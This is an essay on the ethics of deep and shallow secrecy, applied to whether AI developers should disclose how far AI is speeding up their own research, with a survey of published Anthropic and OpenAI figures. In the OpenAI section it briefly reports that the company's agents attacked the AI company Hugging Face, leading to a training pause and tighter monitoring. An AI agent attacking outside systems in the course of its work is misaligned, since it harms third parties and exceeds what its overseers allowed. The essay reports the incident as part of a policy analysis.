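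As a defender might point out, everybody knew the government was secretly monitoring suspected terrorists, so the secret was shallow if the programme is described as a detail of that known policy. But people cared about whether there was a warrant, and the public record misled them about that. A careful citizen who read the 1978 statute would have concluded that warrantless wiretapping of this kind was not happening, much as the published ban on assassination would lead her to rule out the CIA's plot. A public rule gives people notice only if officials follow it or say when they are not following it.

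Time Three came four years late, when the *New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005. In the presidential election held in the meantime, voters had judged the administration's record on terrorism without knowing about a central part of it. Review after the event is supposed to make up for what citizens could not know at Time Two, but no official procedure would have led to a review at that point.

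Involving a court did not solve the problem either. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the bulk collection of telephone records, the programme that Snowden's leaks later revealed. The statute that the government relied on, which let it demand "tangible things" such as business records, was public, but the court's interpretation of it was secret and, according to Manes, new and aggressive. Somebody who read the statute in 2010 would have known its wording and which court applied it, but not that the government was using it to collect records of almost everyone's phone calls.

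Manes proposes a reform principle that fits this case closely, which is that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. Officials may sometimes need to hide a target, a method or even part of a rule, but the public should still know how much the hidden rules cover. Under this principle, admitting that secrecy exists is not enough. The No-Fly List, which bars people from flying in American airspace, was not a deep secret, because a traveller turned away at the airport would almost certainly suspect it existed. But the government would not tell the public the criteria for being put on the list or taken off it, so travellers could complain about the list without being able to say what was wrong with its rules.

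### When even general notice would spoil the plan

The most obvious objection to Thompson's condition is that acknowledging some secrets would give them away. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, because he argues that self-preservation is the most fundamental business of a democratic government. Many of the people working on the project did not know what they were making. If the government had announced that it was keeping secrets about a nuclear weapon, it would have told Germany and Japan most of what they needed to know.

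The objection applies to fewer secrets than it may seem to. Thompson's condition does not require officials to announce each operation, and the police can publish a rule allowing undercover agents without exposing any of them. Officials also have an incentive to exaggerate the harm that notice would do. Manes notes that the government continued many of its surveillance programmes after the exposure in 2005. It evidently still thought them worth running once their targets had some warning. The warning may have done some damage, but the government's decision to continue suggests that total silence was convenient rather than necessary for at least some of the programmes.

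Mokrosinska has a different reply for the remaining cases, in which no useful notice is possible. In an essay for the American Philosophical Association, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she considers whether necessity can make such secrecy legitimate. The usual argument, which philosophers call threshold deontology, is that officials must respect citizens' rights until the consequences of doing so become bad enough, and may then override them. She worries that officials can keep lowering the threshold by saying that each new unforeseen threat requires it. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about emergency laws. Even with a list of every emergency that would justify suspending the law, he suggests, a government facing a crisis not on the list could claim that the crisis justifies suspending the list.

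Her practical evidence comes from Britain, where ministers can veto the release of information in "exceptional circumstances". They used the veto to withhold minutes of the Cabinet meetings that discussed the invasion of Iraq. The Information Commissioner observed that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to disclose Cabinet minutes, the most significant proceedings would by definition always count as exceptional.

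This argument shows that a threshold is hard to enforce, but not quite that none exists. People can hold on to a principle even when its exceptions are hard to police, and one British veto is thin evidence about emergencies in general. Mokrosinska takes a stronger point from the philosopher Eric Boot. The surveillance that Snowden revealed depended on judgments about how dangerous terrorism was and how much privacy people should give up to prevent it. Reasonable citizens disagree about both. Because officials kept the programme secret, the public could not join the argument about whether it was necessary.

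Mokrosinska does not conclude that officials must always disclose. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. Officials justify an act by giving reasons for it that hold in advance. If they could not do so, the result can still vindicate them if, all things considered, nobody has reason to regret the act. Even then, the act was wrong and they had no authority to do it. On this view, the Manhattan Project may have been the right choice, but its deep secrecy was still undemocratic.

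### When the notice is too vague

Notice can also be so general that people learn nothing from it. Mokrosinska reports that Thompson conceded in an earlier book that a judgment about a general policy often misses what is controversial in a particular application. For example, someone can approve of secret intelligence against terrorists without having formed a view on a database of everyone's phone calls.

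The categories also grow. "National security" once brought to mind invasions and spies. Mokrosinska notes that a British statute of 1989 charged the Security Service with protecting the nation's economic well-being, and that an American statute of 1991 linked security with the economy in similar terms. Officials have since applied the language of security to energy, climate change, public health and finance. European governments that call immigration a security threat have been able to treat parts of its enforcement as secret. A citizen who agreed decades ago that the state may keep secrets "for national security" agreed to secrecy about far fewer subjects.

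Thompson's supporters can answer that this is bad second-order publicity, and that the remedy is to describe the secrecy more precisely. That is a fair answer, but a more precise description also gives more help to an adversary, so officials face the original dilemma again on a smaller scale. How much detail they can safely give will vary by policy, but they can at least say when they have extended an old category to a new subject, which would rarely reveal anything about a particular operation.

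### Mokrosinska's alternative to informed consent

Mokrosinska's deeper criticism is that Thompson tries to solve a problem that does not exist. She accepts that secrecy threatens accountability, but she draws on a general account of political authority to deny that it threatens authorisation.

A government with authority can give people a duty simply by making a law, even if they don't agree that the law is good. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature "content-independence", because the duty comes from the law's source rather than from what it requires. The clearest cases are those where people need to coordinate. Which side of the road a country drives on does not much matter, as long as the government picks one and everyone knows which. Several prominent theories of democracy extend the idea to disagreements about justice, arguing that people who will never agree on the best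 policy can still accept the one that a fair democratic procedure produces.

If this is right, citizens authorise policies by authorising the government to make them under certain rules, not by examining each one. Whether they have authorised a policy then doesn't depend on its content or on whether they know that content. They can therefore authorise policies whose content officials hide from them, and second-order publicity isn't needed to make up for their ignorance.

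The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects that the government has authority so that it can guide people's conduct, and nobody can follow a directive she has never heard of. Mokrosinska replies that many directives do not address the public. Intelligence agents must know their instructions for gathering information abroad, for example, but those instructions do not require ordinary citizens to do anything.

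In her view, citizens can still limit what policies may contain and specify in which areas and on what conditions officials may classify information. But people who cannot see a policy cannot tell whether it stays within those limits, so the problem of accountability returns. She thinks Thompson's publicity goes "some way" towards solving this. Solving the rest requires scrutiny by a body with access to the secrets, and disclosure once the information is no longer sensitive, though disclosure usually comes too late to put anything right. The body's members need a motive to look hard. In Germany, for example, the majority and the opposition take turns chairing the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

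Her defence covers only shallow secrets. She gives two reasons why deep secrets lack democratic authority. First, when an official stamps a file "classified", citizens can recognise this as an instruction to keep away from it. With a deep secret, the restriction is itself hidden, so nobody can recognise it as an instruction. Second, citizens cannot demand an account of a programme if it has never occurred to them that it might exist.

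The argument about instructions is the weaker of the two. Officials who conceal a programme completely do not need anyone to obey an order to stay away, because nobody is trying to get in. The argument does show that citizens who come across a deep secret have no duty to leave it alone, which matters to a journalist or a whistleblower. It does not show that officials were wrong to hide the programme, but the argument about accountability does, at least for anyone who accepts that officials answer to citizens.

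Mokrosinska also ends up closer to Thompson than her criticism suggests. She says that citizens must know a policy's pedigree, meaning the procedure that produced it, but need not know its content. For secret policies, this means knowing that officials make them and under what rules, which is much of what Thompson wanted citizens to know. The two differ mainly over why citizens need to know this. Thompson thinks publicity about secrecy makes both consent and accountability possible. Mokrosinska needs it only for accountability and for the public limits that she builds into authority from the start.

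### Necessary, sufficient, or one factor among several

People who say that the decision to keep a secret should be public may mean that secrecy is never legitimate without such publicity, that publicity is enough to make secrecy legitimate, or just that publicity is one of several things that count in its favour.

There is little reason to think that announcing a secrecy policy is sufficient to justify it. Kant described his publicity test as "only negative", meaning that failing it shows a principle is unjust, but passing it does not show the principle is just. Second-order publicity is limited in much the same way. A government could announce that it will secretly imprison its critics, give its reasons and publish the procedure, and the policy would still be unjust. Even for a decent policy, an announcement achieves little if nobody has the power to follow it up. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy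 Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, argues that disclosure alone often fails to produce the results its advocates promise, and proposes adversarial practices to challenge unjustified secrecy. Condon's examples of lawsuits over surveillance that people knew about but could not prove also count against sufficiency.

Manes treats depth as one of five factors in assessing a secret law. The others are how much the law affects people outside the government, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail about it officials disclose, and how long they will keep it secret. A law becomes more objectionable as it approaches the extreme on any of these. This is a sensible way to rank secrets, and it explains why a secret rule about whom the government may kill troubles people much more than a secret rule about office procedure. It also lets a good score on one factor make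 up for a bad score on another, so a deep secret might be acceptable if it were brief and affected few people.

That trade is harder to justify on grounds of consent and accountability. If citizens have not been told that a kind of secret might exist, they have not authorised it and cannot ask about it, however briefly it is kept. Democratic authority therefore requires the rule on secrecy to be public, including the kinds of information it covers and how far it reaches. Officials need not announce each decision under the rule when they make it, provided they keep within the rule and someone can review the decision later. If they decide to depart from the rule, as the Bush administration did, they must make that decision public too, because otherwise people are relying on a rule that no longer applies.

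On this reading, the condition is less demanding than it sounds. In Pozen's example of the new virus, the health agency could have published its outbreak procedure years earlier without mentioning any particular virus, and people could have debated then how much secrecy they would accept. The assassination plot fails the condition because no government could publish a rule permitting the murder of foreign leaders without alarming all of them, and the published rule forbids assassination.

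That leaves the rare case in which officials acted without authority but may hope to be vindicated. The secrecy of the atomic bomb project ended in August 1945 with the destruction of Hiroshima, and people have been able to argue about whether it was right only because they found out. If officials never disclose what they did, the public cannot judge it, and the officials cannot claim that the public has no reason to regret their choice.

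## Do arguments about state secrecy apply to a private AI developer?

The distinction between deep and shallow secrets began in private law. Scheppele studied opposing parties in court, such as the buyer and seller of a house, and Pozen notes that most scholars who used her terms stayed with contracts, commercial law and insider trading. Only a few writers applied the distinction to the state, adding arguments about consent and accountability. A frontier developer is a private party, but the original theory may not carry over to it directly, because Scheppele's parties usually had dealings with each other. Many of the people whom faster AI research may affect have no dealings with the company doing it, as customers or otherwise, and they don't have the relationship to it that citizens have to a state.

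### Arguments that need a state, and arguments that do not

Part of the case against deep government secrecy depends on a government acting in its citizens' name, spending their taxes and getting its authority from them. None of this is true of a company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Thompson's point that citizens cannot authorise what officials hide from them doesn't apply, because the public never authorised the company's research. The objection that a small group represents the public badly doesn't apply either, because the company's employees don't represent the public.

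These arguments apply in a narrower form within the company. Directors run the business with shareholders' money, so a shareholder could complain about secrecy much as a citizen does, but her complaint would entitle only investors to the information, not the public. Public funding can also give taxpayers a claim to information that they would not otherwise have. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, describes how Bank of America called its executive bonuses trade secrets, although many of them came out of public bailout funds.

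Other arguments apply to anyone who keeps a secret, whether a state or a company. The buyer of the house without running water at night would have been just as unable to protect himself if the seller had been a ministry. Scheppele's view that the law should protect people from ruin caused by secrets does not depend on who keeps them. A dozen executives can reinforce one another's mistakes as easily as a dozen intelligence officers can. Pozen says that the keepers of a deep secret take power for themselves by deciding alone, and this can happen in any organisation.

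Scheppele's theory covers only strategic secrets, which someone keeps to influence what other people do or feel, and not secrets kept just for privacy. As Saks explains it, when someone uses information strategically, the people he is trying to influence are entitled to equal access to it if the decision is theirs to make. Even if a developer says it is hiding its methods from rivals and not trying to influence the public, it knowingly keeps both in ignorance, because it cannot tell the public without also telling its rivals. The public's claim then depends largely on whether the public has a decision to make. Legislators do, because they can regulate AI research, and so do the voters who elect them.

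### The unannounced product

Companies often keep deep secrets. A phone maker may work for three years on a device that no outsider has imagined, and hardly anyone thinks it should have announced that it was hiding something. Why, then, should a developer have to reveal that AI is speeding up its research?

The law supports the phone maker. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) explain the usual reason for protecting trade secrets with the example of a ride-sharing company that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm for matching riders with drivers. Patent and copyright law do not cover the algorithm, and an employee could copy it and leave for a competitor. Without some protection, the company might never develop it. Trade secret law lets the owner sue people who improperly take, use or disclose such information, as long as it is secret, the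 owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and the secrecy has economic value. The owner does not have to register the secret or disclose that it exists, whereas patent applications typically become public after eighteen months. The courts can therefore protect a company's secret even if no outsider suspects that it exists.

Lemley (2015), in *Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that trade secret law encourages disclosure because it lets companies share information more safely with employees and business partners. He adds that companies in some industries would otherwise spend too much on keeping secrets. In Pozen's terms, the law may make business secrets shallower by allowing more people to know them, though those people must keep them confidential.

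But the phone is a special case because of timing. By the time a customer has to decide whether to buy it, it is on sale and reviewers have taken it apart, so the secret was deep only while she had nothing to decide. The phone maker's rivals do suffer from the surprise, but they accepted that risk when they entered the market. Legislators, however, may be able to influence how a company builds an AI system only before it exists. In that case, learning about the research afterwards does not help them.

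Another difference may be the size of the effects, although size alone does not create a duty to warn. A company that invents a much cheaper battery may put thousands of people at other companies out of work, and it owes none of them a warning. It matters more whether people can recover from the harm. Merck withdrew its drug Vioxx after it caused heart attacks and strokes. The company had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data showing signs of these risks several years earlier, but trade secrecy kept the data from independent researchers, and the link became public only through litigation. Buccafusco and colleagues put the possible death toll at tens of thousands. Later disclosure could not undo those deaths. Scheppele's rule about ruin would cover faster AI research if it could do harm on that scale, but people disagree about whether it could.

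Customers can also refuse to buy a phone, while people who live near a gas well cannot easily avoid the chemicals that a fracking company pumps underground. Fracking companies have withheld the names of their chemicals even from medical staff treating accident victims. AI research is more like the well, since cancelling a subscription does not protect anyone from the next model's effects on their job or safety. But the neighbours only need to know what they may be exposed to, not everything the company knows about extracting gas. By the same reasoning, outsiders would be entitled to know how fast AI research is going but not how the developer made it faster.

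That separation is imperfect, because a developer that says AI has doubled the speed of its research also tells its rivals that this is possible and worth paying for. Under Richard Posner's economic theory of privacy, which Saks describes, a company would own information about itself that it had invested in, such as a trade secret, but not the knowledge that it pollutes. A speedup factor somewhat resembles both, since the developer paid for the methods behind it, and perhaps for the measurement, but the number also describes something that affects other people.

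### Power without public office

Kapczynski argues that trade secret law now gives companies power over the public as well as over competitors. Social media companies, for example, use undisclosed rules to decide what hundreds of millions of Americans see. One could similarly argue that a company that sets the pace of an important technology is making a public decision and should answer for it as public officials do.

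A private AI developer has influence but not authority. It cannot tax or imprison anyone, and it has to obey the law like everybody else, so it might not have to justify itself as a government would. But this relies on the law to restrain the developer, and legislators cannot restrain what they do not know about. The developer may therefore owe them enough information to decide whether to keep leaving the matter to the company.

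The developer could answer that legislators have already decided what companies may keep secret. Every American state except New York has enacted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and Congress added a federal law in 2016. These statutes resemble Pozen's Time One, when the people publicly decide what others may keep from them. But Kapczynski shows that the statutes now rule out very little. Google, for instance, claimed trade secret protection for a North Carolina data centre's water and energy use, the money invested in it and the number of people who would work there. Energy use and staff numbers are close to the two things that Chan and colleagues thought outsiders could estimate about AI research. Citizens who read these statutes learn mainly that companies may be hiding almost anything of commercial value. That is little more notice than they would get from a law allowing the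 president to run any secret programme the president considers necessary.

Kapczynski finds a different rule in older Supreme Court cases, which put the public's right to know ahead of trade secrets. Under that rule, legislators may require companies to disclose information as a condition of taking part in a market whenever it helps to show the nature of a product or service. This would cover a model that a company sells, but less clearly its in-house research, because customers learn little about a model from how fast the company built it. Levine and Sarnoff, in *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*, would go further by letting governments compel companies to share trade secrets whenever this is necessary to protect lives, health or the economy. In-house research would qualify if it were dangerous enough.

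### Other ways for information to be hidden

Dreyfuss calls a trade secret deep if independent invention, reverse engineering and the legal defences that allow some disclosures all fail to reveal it, even when people know that it exists. Besides medical supplies, her examples are the algorithms and training data needed to protect people's fundamental rights when AI makes decisions about them, and the repair and component information that would help people reuse goods. She discusses proactive ways to require disclosure that would still serve the legitimate goals of trade secrecy.

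Internal AI acceleration is a good candidate for a deep secret in her sense, even if everyone suspects it, because nobody can buy a developer's research process and reverse-engineer it. A rival may discover the same methods, but it will have its own reasons to keep them secret.

Buccafusco and colleagues discuss information whose value to society nobody can judge without seeing it. They imagine a music streaming service with a secret algorithm for choosing songs. The algorithm may just be good at guessing what listeners like, or it may also discriminate against independent artists. The law should protect it in the first case and expose it in the second. But a judge can't tell which case applies without a long expert study, and that study may need more people than she can consult in confidence. Once the algorithm is public, there is no secret left to protect. They call this problem trade secrecy's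 information paradox.

Existing legal tests do not distinguish legitimate trade secrets from hidden evidence of harm. They establish only that a secret is valuable to the company, and a company has at least as much reason to hide evidence of harm as to hide a good idea. A tax on secrecy would also fail, because companies would pay it to protect their most damaging secrets.

Confidential review by a regulator would work better in principle, but Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that governments would pay for it. The US patent office has more than 8,000 examiners, while the Federal Trade Commission has had ten people to handle more than 1,500 records requests a year. Buccafusco and colleagues also consider requiring a watchdog group to post a bond, which it would lose if the information turned out to be harmless. However, a bond large enough to compensate the company would probably be more than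 the group could afford.

They favour separate limits for particular subjects, but don't expect these to solve the whole problem. One proposal they discuss would have the FDA publish safety and efficacy data on approved drugs without being asked. Patents already reward companies for developing the drugs, so it is doubtful that keeping the data secret adds much incentive. An AI developer could argue that it has no such substitute for secrecy, because its lead depends on keeping its methods secret. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper on trade secrets and AI, nevertheless argues that the law protects AI companies' source code and algorithms too strongly, at the expense of accountability.

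The paradox mostly concerns shallow secrets, since a journalist who asks for an algorithm already knows that it exists. Nobody asks about a deep secret because outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. A company can make a deep secret shallow by saying what kind of information it is withholding, usually without revealing the content. Outsiders still won't know whether the secret is harmful, but they can debate who should be allowed to examine it.

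### Pozen's measures inside a company

Pozen wrote his measures of depth for governments, and they need some adjustment for a company. For example, one measure is the number of people who know a secret, but thousands of employees may know something that no outsider suspects. The number matters to Pozen largely because people talk, and confidentiality agreements are meant to stop them. Companies have a legal reason to use these agreements widely, because courts often treat them as the most important evidence of reasonable efforts to protect a secret.

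An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement still knows the secret and can object to it inside the company. But she cannot safely discuss it with an outsider, so she makes the secret less shallow than someone free to speak would. It therefore makes sense to count the people who know separately from those who may tell somebody able to act. A federal exception protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the acceleration is legal, this exception is unlikely to help.

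**What sorts of people know.** Safety staff have a different job from the researchers, like the Justice Department lawyers in Pozen's example of an assassination plot, but the same employer. Directors can overrule managers, but they too may think that silence is good for the company. Investors add a financial point of view and may want to spread good news about research. Outside auditors add more variety because their reputations depend on accuracy, but a contract may stop them from publishing what they find. Government officials add the most because they answer to the public and may be able to compel the company to act. A rival developer's staff add little variety, even if they can guess a good deal from their own work, because they have similar training and similar reasons for silence. A company also has no equivalent of the opposition party that Pozen expects to expose secrets in Congress.

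Information that a developer gives the government may not reach the public. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, federal agencies can withhold commercial information from people who request it if the company treats it as private, even if nobody shows that releasing it would cause substantial harm. A secret that a developer shares only with a regulator therefore lies somewhere in the middle of Pozen's continuum. The Vioxx case is a reason not to rely on that arrangement, since the FDA had the data for years.

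Outsiders learn more from a figure for how much faster a company's researchers work with AI than from a statement that they use it, and more still from an account of what the company expects to happen next. But public promises can mislead outsiders, as the published ban on assassination would in Pozen's example. If a developer promised to announce when AI could do most of its research and then broke the promise, the secret would be deeper, because outsiders would take the developer's silence to mean that AI could not yet do so.

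**When they know.** Acceleration has no single date, unlike the killing of a prime minister. Outsiders need to learn of it while they can still influence how the company uses its faster research, and a fixed delay uses up more of that time as progress speeds up. If AI progress ran at four times its earlier pace, a six-month delay in reporting would cover as much progress as two years did before.

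### What carries over

With these adjustments, Pozen's measures apply to a company, and so do the arguments about searching, self-protection and bad judgment. If a developer completely hides its acceleration, outsiders cannot ask about it, prepare for it or point out the developer's mistakes. This is a real disadvantage to them, but the phone maker's case shows that it does not by itself create a duty to disclose.

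The argument that secrecy needs the public's authorisation does not apply to a private AI developer, so the company can keep a secret without first asking citizens to approve a rule allowing it.

A duty to tell the public that the secret exists depends on a further, disputed premise. Either the effects of acceleration must be grave, hard to reverse and hard to avoid, or legislators must need to be able to decide about the pace of AI research. People who expect slightly better software will compare the secret to the unannounced phone, while people who expect AI systems to design their own successors soon will compare it to Vioxx. Companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the disagreement, so the public may need some of the information to find out whether it is entitled to the rest.

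## What have AI developers disclosed about AI speeding up their research?

The companies have chosen to publish some of their evidence, though they had published little by the start of 2026. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The participants came from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. They agreed that frontier developers already used their best models to help build better ones, and that researchers often began using a new model before its public release.

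Much of the detail was anecdotal. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in half an hour what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer had used in-house tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. They also doubted that more data would settle how far automation could go, because people who expect progress to level off make different assumptions about how research works from those who expect it to explode.

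Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more over the rest of the year, first in articles about their own work and then in the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's code counts and staff survey

In mid-2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented internal data on how staff use Claude, the company's family of models. Its headline figure was that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of the findings, gives it as the first quarter of 2023. A speedup factor can't be interpreted without a baseline, but the choice makes little difference here because output per engineer was flat until 2025.

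Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to write more than they need. But a model may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote a similar share of the company's code. These percentages measure how much code the models wrote, not how much of the work they did. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and an afternoon checking it, the program still counts as Claude's. The share is also near its maximum, so a rise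 from 80 to 100 percent could accompany either a slight speedup in research or a tenfold one.

A survey of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, which the company ran in March 2026, came closer to measuring research. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed some developers down. The survey also compared Mythos Preview only with no AI, so it does not show how much more the model helped than its predecessors did.

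Some of the additional output was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic four years of research.

Anthropic also tested Claude on parts of the research process, repeatedly asking new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure speedups in real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

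In a more open-ended test, a group of Claude agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight, studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

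Judgment about what to do next may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each of those moments and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a bad decision, but letting it make every decision would make many of the good ones worse.

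### OpenAI's agents and its research intern

*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 6, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. To calculate this ratio, OpenAI added up its agents' running time, converted the total into eight-hour days, and compared it with the staff's working time. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's.

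This figure measures effort. Three agents that run for eight hours count as three agent-workdays whether or not they solve the researcher's problem. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that humans work. As *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) noted, the number may sound as if AI were providing three additional researchers, but OpenAI did not claim that.

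Other measures of use have risen even faster and are no easier to interpret. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that its Codex coding system generated 56 times as much text and code for the median active user in the research department in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase in the legal department was 13-fold, though OpenAI's lawyers presumably did not do 13 times as much legal work.

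OpenAI also said it had met a goal, announced in 2025, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is the automated AI researcher that Altman expects, which it aims to have by March 2028.

The success rates help show what "intern" means in practice. Between January and July, agents' success rates generally rose on tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months of data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so the rates may not hold for more ambiguous research. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents'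 output.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, and researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to be slower than all these published figures suggest. It reasons that as agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which hold up everything else, and that computing power may also become scarcer. OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, and many of its staff have the same impression, but it gives no speedup factor for research as a whole.

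In the same article, OpenAI disclosed that in July, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks while staff strengthened security and monitoring. On August 7, OpenAI added further restrictions to one model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, researchers used 59 percent less computing power for models of Astra's class, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. An outsider who heard only that OpenAI had restricted Astra would have greatly overestimated how much this type of research slowed down. OpenAI published these details as part of an argument that developers should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement,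 meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Later in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure that attracted the most attention.

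IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's involvement on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, compared with less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent, but did none of the work entirely on its own.

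The index is more informative than a count of lines of code because it covers research as well as programming, and its level of full autonomy gives outsiders a fixed point to watch for. The change since February is also large enough to suggest that it is real, even if the ratings are rough. But Claude rated its own contribution, using records that outsiders cannot inspect. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the research goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks and researchers still have to wait for the other three-quarters, the research as a whole may be only a little faster.

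### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours on a project, 10 of them writing code and 30 choosing the experiment, waiting for it to run, checking the code and interpreting the results. AI now makes the coding eight times faster, so it takes 1.25 hours and the whole project takes 31.25. She completes 1.28 times as many projects as before. Even if the coding took no time, she would complete only 1.33 times as many.

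Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The researcher may still produce eight times as much code if she adds tools and side experiments she used to skip, but she skipped them because they mattered less.

Even a real increase in research labour speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. An AI system's capabilities depend on how much computing power the developer trains it with and how efficiently the software uses that power. To improve the software, researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up only by the square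 root of the increase in labour, so four times the labour with the same computing power for experiments makes software improve twice as fast.

Overall progress also speeds up by less than software progress does if computing power grows no faster than usual. Suppose that in a normal year, software improvements triple what a developer gets from each unit of computing power, and the developer also triples its computing power. Together these give a ninefold improvement. Two years' progress in one would require an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, software must improve 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary software progress. By the square-root rule, this takes nine times the research labour.

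The table applies these assumptions to some of the published figures. Each number is a multiple of the pace or amount before AI helped.

| Assumption | Research labour | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only coding becomes eight times faster | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| The staff survey's median is right | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Eight times the code means eight times the labour | 8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
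| Overall progress doubles | 9 | 3 | 2 |

So the same amount of code could accompany AI progress 7 percent faster or 90 percent faster, depending on what else the researchers can speed up. The model is crude, and all the gains will be smaller if experiments are more of a bottleneck than assumed. Cotra also notes that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a developer needs ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, she estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take perhaps ten times as much labour as before, but she calls the estimate very uncertain.

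The same arithmetic also implies that if AI alone doubled overall progress, the researchers themselves must be working several times faster than before, even though a doubling sounds much smaller than eight times the code.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treat a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the July 2026 version gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two.

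The policy explicitly distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic must compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained before it had such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic would not meet the threshold if it went twice as fast just because it had bought far more chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

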